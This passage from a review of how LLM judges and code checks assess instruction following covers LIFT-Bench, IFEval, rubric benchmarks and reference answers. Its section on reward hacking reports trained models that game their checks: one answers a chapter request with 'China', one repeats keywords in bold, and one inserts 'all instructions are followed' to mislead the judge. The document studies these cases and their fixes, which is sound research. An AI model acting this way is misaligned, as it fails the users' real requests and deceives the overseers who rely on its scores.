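Qwen2.5-32B caught 5% of the violations when it was shown the whole document. Only 4 of the 26 pairs it flagged were violations, whereas 26 pairs chosen at random would include about 7 on average. Gemma caught 13%, and most of the few pairs it flagged were violations.

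Both judges had the full original instructions and a direct question about the constraint, so showing a judge an instruction does not ensure that the judge checks it properly. A developer who pastes the whole request and output into a judging prompt may get little more than automatic approval.

Showing only the passage helped Gemma a lot. It caught 23 more violations and raised only 3 more false alarms. The result was more mixed for Qwen2.5-32B, which caught 45 more violations but raised 74 more false alarms. It became much more likely to flag passages in general, and only a third of its flags were right.

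Every judge shown the passage had a higher macro-F1 than every judge shown the whole document, as Goldstein and colleagues stress. But Qwen2.5-32B raised 96 false alarms with the passage, while Gemma raised 3 with the whole document.

### Finding the passage and judging it

According to Goldstein and colleagues, a judge reading a long document misses violations mostly because it doesn't find the relevant passage, rather than because it misjudges it. Gemma's counts don't support this very well. It missed 68 violations when shown the whole document and 45 when shown only the relevant passage, where there was nothing left to locate. The narrower view therefore removed only about a third of its misses. The experiment also removed the rest of the document and the rest of the request together, so either could have been the distraction.

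Showing the judge the whole section instead of just the table or list in question changed macro-F1 by at most a point, and so did adding the grading rubric. The benefit apparently comes from cutting the text from the whole document to a section.

Research on translation suggests that the judge may not need to work without the document. In *Same evaluation, more tokens* (Domhan and Zhu, 2025), three commercial models from 2024 marked errors in translations of different lengths. They found fewer errors in a whole document than in the same document split into short segments. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error list for a whole document averaged about 300 tokens (word fragments), while its lists for the separate segments added up to about 1,000.

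Domhan and Zhu then kept the whole document in the prompt but asked about one sentence at a time. This largely stabilised the number of errors marked, and for long documents the marked errors also matched human annotations better. A judge can evidently handle a long text when asked about a specific part of it. Naming the section in the question might therefore provide much of LIFT's benefit, but Goldstein and colleagues did not test that.

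A judge asked a narrow question can miss errors outside it. Domhan and Zhu note that their method can't penalise a translation for leaving out an entire sentence, because no question covers it. Similarly, a judge that sees one section of a report can't notice that another section contradicts it. LIFT-Bench partly makes up for this by using code to check that every section in the outline exists and contains some prose.

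Extra text seems to do less harm when it surrounds the source material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared judges that saw the material an output had to respect with judges that didn't. On a collection of claims labelled against their sources, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Guessing would give 0.5. In another test, hiding the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only 2 to 5 points. So a developer should probably make sure the judge gets the material it needs before worrying about how much else comes with it.

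Other studies confirm the direction of the LIFT result but not its size. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), models looked for known errors in scientific papers, first with the full paper and then with only the page that contained the error. Seeing only that page raised recall by 13.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.5 for o3, but by only about 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemma's gain in LIFT was 29 points. The single-page test used just 36 cases, and its models had no list of constraints to check. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) reports that F1 for finding errors in financial documents fell from 58% on short stock research reports to 10% on long bond prospectuses, though the two types of document differ in much more than length.

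### How far to trust the counts

The sample doesn't represent LIFT-Bench as a whole, because Goldstein and colleagues stratified it by the verdicts of their original judge, Qwen2.5-32B shown the passage. That judge flagged 145 of the 305 pairs, nearly half, so pairs it flags are probably far more common in the sample than in ordinary use.

This inflates both its recall and its false alarms. In the sample, 34% of the pairs it flagged were real violations, as were 18% of the pairs it passed. If it flagged one pair in five in ordinary use, then out of 1,000 pairs it would catch about 68 violations among the 200 it flagged and miss about 145 among the 800 it passed. Its recall would be about 32%, compared with 63% in the sample, and it would raise false alarms on about 17% of met constraints, compared with 42%. The other judges' figures could also be off, but the direction is harder to determine.

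The labels also favour judges that received only the passage, because the annotators saw the same passage and constraint as those judges. If a document covered a required point under the wrong heading, a judge with the whole document could reasonably pass it, and its verdict would count as a miss. The label is still right by LIFT's rules, since the constraint belongs to one section. But some of those misses may be disagreements about where the content belongs, not failures to notice that it is missing from that section.

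Despite both problems, the difference between the two settings is probably real for Gemma, which caught 10 violations in one and 33 in the other. Even in the better setting, it missed 58% of the violations in the sample. Goldstein and colleagues doubt that better prompts alone will fix this. They suggest training a dedicated judge or, with less effort, adjusting the passing score. The judge rates each passage from 1 to 5, and they set the passing score at 4 by hand without testing it against the human labels.

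### Constraints that code can check

A short program can check some constraints without a judge. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with 25 types of such constraints, including word limits, forbidden words, the number of bullet points, valid JSON and avoiding commas. A program can count words exactly, whereas the judges in *The Stability Trap* seemed to estimate the count.

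Code can still be wrong about edge cases. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model writes the sentence in bold, the formatting marks prevent an exact match, and the program raises a false alarm. IFEval therefore also has a loose score, which checks eight versions of each response, some without the bold marks or without the first or last line, and passes the response if any version complies. This removes some false alarms but can miss some violations, since a response that is slightly too long may pass once its first line is removed. GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts under the strict score and 79.3% under the loose one.

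A program can't check other constraints. Zhou and colleagues mention "write with a funny tone", for which the standard is unclear. One of their prompts asks the model to repeat the request word for word, then give a funny name for a new time zone. Code can check the repeated request against the original, but it can't determine whether "Timey-Wimey 5:28" is funny. Most of LIFT-Bench's content constraints are similar. A program can count how often a section uses "tournament", but it can't determine whether the section explains why the tournament matters.

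Models soon did well on IFEval, so Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, wrote 58 harder types of constraint for a new benchmark, IFBench. One constraint requires two statements for every question. This benchmark is separate from the set of answer pairs, also called IFBench, on which Wen and colleagues tested judges. Pyatkin and colleagues also released IFTrain, which has 29 other types for training models. They acknowledge that many constraints in real requests are hard to check, and that easily checked ones can seem contrived.

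When code can check the constraints, its results make good feedback. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers to IFEval prompts. An instruction to revise, with no other feedback, raised the share of constraints met from 84% to 87%. An exact list of the broken constraints raised it to 90%. Comments from an LLM judge that hadn't seen the task lowered it to 70%. In an exploratory test, comments from a judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints lowered it nearly as much. A reviewer that lacks the constraints can therefore miss violations and also give advice that creates new ones.

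### Passing every check without doing the task

A program that counts words doesn't check what they are about, so an output can meet every constraint and still be useless. This is the opposite of the failure in LLMBar, where the polished answers ignored the instruction. Passing useless outputs becomes a serious problem when developers use the program's result as a training reward, because the model can learn to satisfy the check instead of the user, which researchers call reward hacking.

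Goldstein and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and, separately, on their own LIFT-Train. The reward for IFTrain depends only on code checks, while the reward for LIFT-Train also includes an LLM judge's verdicts on whether each section covers the required content. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after training. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench assess responses against lists of requirements.

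| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each kind of training mostly improved the model on constraints like those used in that training. The changes on the last two benchmarks are small enough to be noise, so they provide little evidence about reward hacking.

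The outputs are much better evidence. During training on IFTrain, the median answer on a fixed set of test prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. By the end, 38% of the answers were under 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word appearing more than four times. The model answered "China" and got full marks. Another prompt posed a maths problem and required nested quotation marks, and the model produced a long string of ascending numbers in quotation marks. Under LIFT-Train, no answer under 30 words scored 0.8 or higher.

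LIFT-Train's prompts call for whole documents, which could explain why its answers stayed long. To make the prompts more like IFTrain's, Goldstein and colleagues also trained on a version without outlines. The answers did not collapse in length with that version either, although its topics still differed from IFTrain's.

LIFT's reward is probably also easier to game than the paper suggests. The formula gives 10% of the score to the outline and 90% to everything else, including required keywords and languages, which are checked by code. In a task with equal numbers of code-checked and judged constraints, a document with the right headings and keywords but none of the required content would score about 55%. The paper instead says that a response which meets every formatting constraint but has no meaningful document scores close to zero. The same judge scores responses in both training and LIFT-Bench,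 so part of the 40-point gain on LIFT-Bench could come from the model learning which violations this judge misses.

Pyatkin and colleagues had already seen reward hacking in their own models. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required certain keywords, highlighted text and at least 972 words. The trained model just repeated the keywords in bold.

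The problem extends beyond small experimental models. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models on IFBench and had three strong LLM judges rate how well each response answered the underlying request. Models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in a response, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The judges gave this 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for its answer to the same request without the constraint.

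When Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations with a code-checked reward, the share of IFBench prompts on which the models met the constraints rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a strange constraint can rule out any good answer. But that doesn't explain this result, because quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the models had met the constraints with better answers before training.

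Developers can reduce the problem by also rewarding the answer itself. Yoon and colleagues added a bonus for responses whose probability given the request alone was close to that of the model's answers before training. This kept quality at 4.59, but responses passed the constraint check on only 34.6% of prompts. Similarly, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model's score, which preserved most of the general quality but cut the IFBench score from 44.6 to 30.

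LLM judges can also supply the missing check. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe a model that has to write a blog title in double angle brackets and returns only the word "title" inside them. They added a judge that checks whether the response fulfils the purpose of the request, and withheld the reward if the response failed this check. On prompts designed to invite such shortcuts, the share of responses that took one fell from 14.5% to 7.6%.

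*VerIF* (2025) tested what each kind of check contributes to training. Removing the LLM judge lowered scores on all three instruction-following benchmarks, by 8 to 13 points. Removing the code checks lowered scores by 8.3 points on IFEval and 2 points on another benchmark, but raised them by 1 point on the third.

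## Rubrics written for each task in MultiChallenge and AdvancedIF

Developers often give a judge a rubric, written for the particular instruction, to show what the response must do. The score then depends on how well the judge answers the rubric's questions and whether those are the right questions.

### From an instruction to a score

Suppose a nursery manager asks a chatbot for an email to parents. The email must say that the nursery will close on 14 March, give the emergency childcare number, leave out the reason for the closure (a staff member's illness), stay under 120 words and sound friendly. To make a rubric, someone turns each requirement into a yes-or-no question, worded so that "yes" means the email meets it. They may weight the questions by importance.

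| Question | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does the email say that the nursery will close on 14 March? | 100 | Yes |
| Does it give the emergency childcare number? | 80 | Yes |
| Does it leave out the reason for the closure? | 100 | No |
| Is it under 120 words? | 40 | Yes |
| Does it sound friendly? | 30 | Yes |

This invented email reveals the illness but meets the other four of the five requirements, or 80%. Its weighted average is 250 out of 350, or 71%. Under all-or-nothing scoring, which requires a "yes" to every question, it scores zero. The manager would presumably prefer the zero, since the sentence revealing the illness makes the whole email unusable.

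If the rubric's author forgets the third question, the same email gets full marks under all three methods. Even a perfect judge would miss the problem, because it is never asked about the reason. A vague question can also let a bad email pass. If the second question asks only for "a phone number", an email with the wrong number passes. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example of a missing criterion that leaves a factual error unchecked, and another of an underspecified criterion that lets a wrong answer pass.

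### One question per conversation in MultiChallenge

A rubric can consist of a single question. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, tested chatbots on 273 conversations of up to ten turns, averaging about 1,230 words. The chatbot has to write the next reply, and each conversation tests one of four abilities:

- instruction retention: obeying a rule from the first message, such as never recommending films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18
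- inference memory: using a relevant detail that the user mentioned earlier
- versioned editing: returning to the right earlier draft of, say, a schedule
- self-coherence: not abandoning a correct earlier statement when the user contradicts it

In one inference-memory conversation, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that their girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. The rubric question is whether any of the recipes contains nuts. A judge can answer it from the recipes alone.

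Sirdeshmukh and colleagues compared judges given such a question with judges given the whole conversation and general pass and fail criteria for the ability. The table shows how often each agreed with human raters.

| Ability | Conversation and general criteria | Rubric question |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 44.4% | 92.3% |
| Inference memory | 37.5% | 94.6% |
| Versioned editing | 31.8% | 94.9% |
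| Self-coherence | 31.1% | 94.1% |
| Overall | 37.3% | 94.0% |

People passed only about 23% of the responses, so a judge that failed every response would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. The judges without the question agreed with people far less often, so they must have passed most of the bad responses. They caught about 18% of the bad responses if they raised no false alarms, and at most 49% if they wrongly failed every good response. With the question, the judges caught at least 92%.

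The improvement is large, but a person had already done the hardest part of the judging. Whoever wrote the question about nuts had noticed the allergy, remembered it and connected it to the desserts. The question writers also used only questions that current models could answer, and Sirdeshmukh and colleagues left out conversations for which the writers couldn't come up with such a question. Agreement would probably be lower on a set of conversations that hadn't been selected this way.

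The rubric questions also shorten what the judge has to read, because they can be answered from the final response alone. As in LIFT, the shorter text may account for some of the gain. The judges were GPT-4o and Claude models from around 2024, which often failed these conversations when tested on them, so newer judges may well do better without rubrics.

One question also covers only one requirement. The user with the nut-allergic girlfriend asked for recipes "with all ingredients listed", but a nut-free recipe without an ingredient list would pass.

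### Expert rubrics in AdvancedIF

A longer rubric can cover more of the request. Human experts wrote the 1,645 prompts in *AdvancedIF*, a benchmark from Meta (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), and most of the prompts come at the end of a longer conversation. The expert who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric of up to 20 criteria, which other people then reviewed. The rubrics average 7.4 criteria for single complex requests, 6.1 where requirements carry over from earlier turns, and 9.8 where a system prompt applies.

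In one AdvancedIF task, a user asks for hikes in the Ozarks. The rubric's seven questions cover the number of hikes, their order, the header format, the length of each description, the position and format of the hiking times, and the replacement of two trails from an earlier answer. The response meets six of the seven requirements, but its headers are bold when they should also be italic and underlined. It fails because AdvancedIF uses all-or-nothing scoring.

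This strictness suits a user who needs every requirement met, but it also lets a single error by the judge change the result for the whole response. If a judge wrongly flagged 3% of met criteria, independently of one another, a perfect response to a ten-criterion prompt would pass only about 74% of the time. One missed violation can also turn a failure into a pass. GPT-5, the best model in the original test, passed 77.9% of the prompts, and some of its failures may have been false alarms.

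OpenAI's o3-mini judged the responses on the benchmark. Its verdicts had an average F1 of 0.723 on a separate set of responses that experts had assessed criterion by criterion. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored only 0.515 with the same prompt, even though it was given the expert criteria.

He and colleagues then trained Llama 4 Maverick to be a better judge. They first fine-tuned it on experts' verdicts and reasons, which raised its F1 to 0.656. Next they used reinforcement learning, rewarding each of the model's many attempts by the share of criteria on which it agreed with the expert. Like accuracy, this reward can favour a lenient judge, but F1 still rose to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's.

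### Who writes the criteria

Experts take a long time to write rubrics. MultiChallenge's annotators took 74 minutes per test item when they edited a machine-written draft and 154 minutes when they started from scratch, though these times include writing the conversation. So developers who need rubrics for many thousands of training prompts have a model write them.

He et al. trained a second copy of Llama 4 Maverick to write rubrics, using thousands of expert examples. Another LLM matched the model's criteria with those experts had written for the same prompts. The F1 for this match rose from 0.639 before training to 0.790 after. If the model omits expert criteria about as often as it adds its own, it omits roughly one in five. Some omissions may be harmless, since two experts wouldn't write identical rubrics either.

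A judge can also write its own rubric before judging. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs of responses selected for difficulty, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Reward models and ordinary LLM judges picked the better response about 40% to 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Judges that first wrote a rubric reached about 58%. Replacing their rubrics with human ones raised accuracy by a further 27 points, so the judges could often apply good criteria that they had failed to write.

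The rubric writers saw only the instruction, not the responses, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the known winner. They did include requirements that the instruction only implies, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to these implicit requirements and consider models good at checking explicit ones. Only 8.8% of the pairs are classed as instruction following, so the gap for a stated word limit or forbidden topic could be much smaller than 27 points.

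Other work finds similar weaknesses. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that generated rubrics tend to focus on surface features such as format and length, and that different models write considerably different rubrics. In *RubricRAG* (2026), generated rubrics captured some of the general intent of human-written ones but missed finer criteria, including clinical ones for health questions. Adding a few example rubrics to the prompt helped only modestly.

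Imperfect criteria can still be better than none. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judges with checklists that GPT-4o wrote by six methods. On 885 pairs from LLMBar and related sets, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. No method of writing the checklist was best for all the judges.

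Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using the checklist selectively. Each judge first voted ten times on each pair of responses without the checklist, then used it only on pairs where the votes conflicted. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. It made no significant difference when the judges scored 250 single responses from 1 to 5.

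The human scores may partly explain the second result. The annotators' ratings of those single responses correlated at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. Furuhashi and colleagues also found that many checklist items with little connection to the human scores closely resembled human-written criteria for the same tasks. The items were apparently reasonable, but the people giving overall scores had not weighed them consistently. A judge that checked those items properly could therefore look worse against the human scores.

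### What rubrics add to training

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a study from Apple, compares two ways for a model to write a checklist. In the direct method, the model receives only the instruction. In the candidate-based method, the model also receives responses of varying quality, lists the ways they could fail, and gives each checklist item a weight from 0 to 100.

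The researchers rated the checklists for 50 instructions by hand, giving the candidate-based lists 82% for comprehensiveness and the direct ones 74%. When GPT-4o rated the lists for all 500 instructions, the direct ones scored higher, at 69% against 65%. So it isn't clear which method covers more, although the candidate-based lists were preferred overall in both evaluations.

To turn a checklist into training feedback, a judge scores the response on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the system averages the scores. If a program can check the item, the system also averages in the program's result, which is either 0 or 100. The weighted average across items determines which of two responses the model is trained to prefer. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after training with different kinds of feedback. The column for FollowBench, another test of explicit constraints, gives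 the average percentage of responses that met every constraint.

| Feedback | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| LLM judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 |
| Direct checklist | 76.9 | 84.3 | 72.8 |
| Candidate-based checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

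The comparison with the plain LLM judge is the most informative because both setups used the same judge model and nearly the same prompt. Without a checklist, the judge's feedback made the trained model slightly worse on all three tests. With the candidate-based checklist, the trained model improved on all three. The scores from one task, translating a greeting into Spanish, suggest why. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95 and 0.

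The paper's title is broader than its results support. On AlpacaEval, which measures general preference, training with Skywork raised the model's win rate from 33.5% to 44.8%, while training with checklists raised it only to 36.2%. In the paper's results, checklists are better for teaching a model to meet stated constraints, but not for everything users like.

He and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Maverick on rubrics, using their rubric writer and trained judge. Its score on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, and its score on MultiChallenge from 37.4% to 40.3%. Its IFEval score, already about 90%, barely changed. A different model, o3-mini, judged the AdvancedIF results, so the gain is unlikely to come only from learning to exploit the training judge's errors.

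Training rewarded a response only if it met every criterion. Rewarding the share of criteria met gave a lower average, 53.6%, but did much better on requirements from earlier turns (64.4% against 56.4%). The benchmark is also scored all-or-nothing, which may favour the stricter reward. A mixture of the two rewards has a published average of 55.7%, but its three category scores average 52.8%, so one of the published figures must be wrong. The best way to combine verdicts for training is still an open question.

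Both projects also found that their rubrics had left out some requirements. In Apple's early experiments, models sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and suit its context. At Meta, the model began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. Meta's researchers added two questions, on whether the response was free of odd additions such as self-praise and whether it ended properly. No user would think to ask for these things, but a model in training can exploit a rubric that omits them.

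### Specialist judges for constraints that code cannot check

Even with a complete rubric, a judge can get individual items wrong. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), who are not the LLMBar team, tested in *TinyJudge* whether judges do better when they assess constraints one at a time. Human experts labelled a sample of 100 cases with constraints that code could check and 100 with constraints that it couldn't, such as tone. The table gives the precision of the judges' verdicts on the second kind.

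| Judge | All constraints at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 88.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.8% | 75.8% |

Every judge improved, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that judges tend to overlook violations when they assess several constraints together. The strongest judge gained least, and the exact gains are uncertain because there were only 100 cases. On the constraints that code could check, a program reached 96.0%, well above any LLM judge.

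Asking a large judge about every constraint separately is slow, so Zeng and colleagues trained three judges with 0.6 billion parameters each, one for style, one for meaning and one for structure. They trained them on the verdicts of Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model. Programs checked the remaining constraints, such as length limits.

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this combination raised its average score on five instruction-following benchmarks from 51.6 to 61.5. With Qwen3-32B as the judge instead, the average reached 57.3. The tiny judges also cut training time from 23.4 hours to 8.1.

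Three of the five benchmarks contain only constraints that code can check, so the average is weak evidence about tone or style. On FollowBench, which includes tone and style constraints, the tiny judges led the large one by only about a point, 70.9 to 69.7. On CFBench, another mixed benchmark, they led 54 to 49.

Zeng and colleagues also report that their method improves reward precision by 12 points over Qwen3-32B. They measured this with a larger version of the tiny judges, with 4 billion parameters each, using reference labels from Gemini 3 Pro. Since the judges had learned from the same model, the test partly measures how closely they match it. If Gemini misses a certain kind of violation, the judges would probably miss it too, and the test wouldn't penalize them.

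The three specialists don't cover everything either. Zeng and colleagues sorted the constraints that need a judge into seven categories and kept the three that helped most in training. A new category would need another specialist.

### When detailed grading instructions add little

An older study seems to contradict the case for rubrics. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave LLM judges increasingly detailed grading instructions and compared their scores with human ratings on 34 criteria from eight datasets. The first prompt was only a request to rate the quality of the response. The second named a criterion, such as fluency, and the third also defined it and described what each score meant. The table gives the average correlation with the human ratings.

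| Judge | General quality | Named criterion | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

For GPT-4-Turbo, naming the criterion helped, but describing it added almost nothing. Phi-3 even got worse with the description.

These descriptions differ from AdvancedIF's rubrics, which each list what one user asked for. The same scale for "logicality" applies to every story, ranging from full of absurd things to entirely in line with common sense. It explains a general quality that a judge can already roughly recognize. The study is therefore good evidence against long definitions of fluency, but weak evidence against listing a user's constraints.

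Descriptions helped more on two collections of stories with less familiar criteria, such as surprise and empathy. On one of them, the average correlation rose from 0.273 to 0.340. A description seems to be useful when the judge couldn't have guessed the standard, and a judge often can't guess a user's particular constraints from the response.

InstruSum, a set of news summaries written to particular requests, is the dataset closest to explicit instructions. The correlation on it was 0.163 when the prompt named the criterion and 0.153 when it gave a full description. But the criteria were general, such as how much information was missing, and the judges did poorly with every prompt. The result doesn't show how they would have done with a separate question about each request.

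All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4-Turbo gained less from the descriptions than the small Llama model did, so newer judges may need even less explanation of familiar qualities. Task-specific criteria would still be needed. In RubricBench, two years later, human rubrics still brought large gains, probably because they contained requirements the models had not worked out for themselves.

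## Comparison with a reference answer in HREF and related studies

A reference answer shows the judge one good response but, unlike a rubric, does not state what makes it good. Developers often have references already, because many datasets include an answer to each instruction. References clearly help judges recognise wrong answers, but it is much less clear that they help judges notice broken constraints.

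### Three ways to use a reference

The oldest method needs no judge, because a program measures how similar each response is to the reference. Suppose a user wants a one-sentence invitation to a team lunch at noon on Friday. It must not name Maria, because the lunch is her surprise leaving party. The reference is "Please join us for lunch at noon on Friday." A chatbot offers two candidates:

- "Please join us for Maria's lunch at noon on Friday."
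- "Come and eat with the team this Friday at midday."

A simple overlap score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The first candidate, the invitation that ruins the surprise, shares nine words with the reference and scores 18/19, or 0.95. The second shares only "at" and "Friday" and scores 4/19, or 0.21, so the program ranks it far lower.

ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, also counts shared words and phrases. Embedding methods convert each text into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, then compare the lists. They should be better at matching "midday" with "noon", but one extra name would probably still change the score very little.

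The second method is to show an LLM judge the reference along with the instruction. The judge can recognise that "midday" means "noon", and the comparison may draw its attention to "Maria's". But the ban on the name appears only in the instruction, so a judge that overlooks it could treat the name as a harmless extra detail.

In the third method, used in LLMBar, the judge answers the instruction itself and uses that answer as the reference. This may reveal a wrong answer if the judge can solve the problem. It is less dependable for constraints, because a judge that overlooks the ban on naming Maria may also name her in its own invitation.

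### Human-written answers in HREF

In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested all but the third method on 438 instructions covering 11 types of task. For eight types, such as brainstorming and rewriting, they took instructions and human answers from an existing dataset. For the other three, which concern scientific text, they hired experts to write both. They sampled responses from 32 models and paired each with a response from Llama-3.1-405B, which gave 1,752 pairs. Longer and shorter responses were about equally common.

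Four people compared each pair of responses without seeing the human-written reference answer. For each group of three of these people, Lyu and colleagues measured how often a judge chose the response that the majority preferred. One person agreed with the majority of the other three 67.0% of the time, and random choices agreed 48.2% of the time.

Llama-3.1-70B had the highest agreement of any judge, both without the human reference answer (66.2%) and with it (67.9%). The table shows how many percentage points each judge's agreement changed when the reference was added.

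| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-3.1-70B | Smallest Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given text | +8.3 | +4.2 | +8.2 | −2.3 |
| Extraction | +1.5 | +3.1 | +5.9 | +1.0 |
| Classification | +5.4 | +5.6 | +2.1 | −2.3 |
| Reasoning over numbers | +3.3 | +0.7 | +7.0 | −0.7 |
| Rewriting | +1.5 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Combining several documents | +4.8 | −2.0 | +2.5 | −3.8 |
| Summarization | +5.7 | +2.5 | −1.1 | −3.2 |
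| Generation | −1.0 | −0.8 | +6.2 | −3.0 |
| Fact checking | +3.5 | +2.8 | −5.0 | +4.7 |
| Open questions | +4.2 | +1.7 | −3.2 | −2.4 |
| Brainstorming | +0.1 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −3.4 |
| All tasks | +3.2 | +1.6 | +1.7 | −1.9 |

The three larger judges all improved on the first four tasks, which Lyu and colleagues describe as having easily verifiable answers. The judges differed on the other tasks. Llama-3.1-70B was the only one that got worse on fact checking and the only one that improved on generation. The tasks average about 40 instructions each, so chance could explain many of the differences of a few points.

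Rewriting is probably the most relevant task for compliance, because many of its instructions ask for a particular tone or format, such as a sentence in the active voice. On this task, the reference answer raised the judges' agreement with people by at most two points. But the two best judges already agreed with people more often than people agreed with one another, so there may have been little room for improvement.

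Even the large gains on questions about a given text may not come entirely from the content of the reference. Always choosing the shorter response matched people's preferences in 65.6% of those pairs, more often than any of the LLM judges did without a reference. A concise human answer may have shown the judges that a short answer was enough. The same explanation wouldn't work for reasoning over numbers, where choosing the shorter response did little better than chance.

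Similarity measures did surprisingly well on some tasks. On fact checking, an embedding model agreed with people 71.5% of the time, more often than any LLM judge did. Lyu and colleagues therefore used embeddings for fact checking and open questions in their final benchmark of 4,258 instructions. For each of the other tasks, they used the method that performed best.

The benchmark's results show a risk of relying on similarity to a human-written answer. On open questions, the early open model dolly-v2-12b had an expected win rate of 75.5% against the baseline, compared with 58.8% for the much stronger Mistral Large. Across all tasks, dolly's rate was 8.6% and Mistral Large's was 47.6%. Dolly may have scored well on open questions because short, plain answers resembled the human ones more closely. Human raters did tend to prefer shorter answers to these questions, but dolly probably didn't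 follow the instructions better than Mistral Large.

Lyu and colleagues also tried references written by GPT-4 Turbo, which helped every LLM judge less than human-written references did. But when the judges compared human answers directly with model answers, they strongly preferred the model answers. A reference can evidently improve a judge's choices even if the judge would rank that reference below the responses being assessed.

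### When the judge cannot solve the problem

References help most clearly when a question has a correct answer. In a small test on MT-bench in 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge two weak models' answers to ten maths questions, presenting the answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Asking it to solve the problem before grading reduced this to 6, but it often copied a mistake from the answers it was judging. The number fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem separately and its solution was included in the judging prompt as a reference.

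Ten questions are too few to establish a precise rate, but the experiment shows why the separate step can help. A solution written without seeing the candidates can't contain mistakes copied from them, though it can contain others.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) corrected the faulty references in MT-bench and wrote 160 new questions about business and finance, with answers from human experts. They had annotators label 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect. They then compared how each of five judges performed on questions it had answered correctly and on those it had answered incorrectly.

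The table gives chance-corrected agreement with the annotators (Cohen's kappa) for three of the judges. Each cell has two figures because the study reports two sets of results.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.52 | 0.92 / 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.83 / 0.81 |
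| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.54 | 0.93 / 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 / 0.13 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.92 / 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.67 / 0.48 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.91 / 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | Incorrect | −0.08 / 0.03 | −0.08 / 0.02 | 0.75 / 0.56 |

On questions that GPT-4o got wrong, its agreement was lower with its own answer as the reference than with no reference, while a human reference raised it above 0.8. An average over all questions can hide this weakness when the judge answers most of them correctly. Developers often most need a reliable judge on the hard questions.

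The test also favored the human reference, because Krumdick and colleagues told the annotators to grade against it even if they thought it contained an error. A judge with the human reference was therefore using much the same answer key as the annotators. In HREF, the human raters never saw the reference, which may be one reason the gains there were only a few points.

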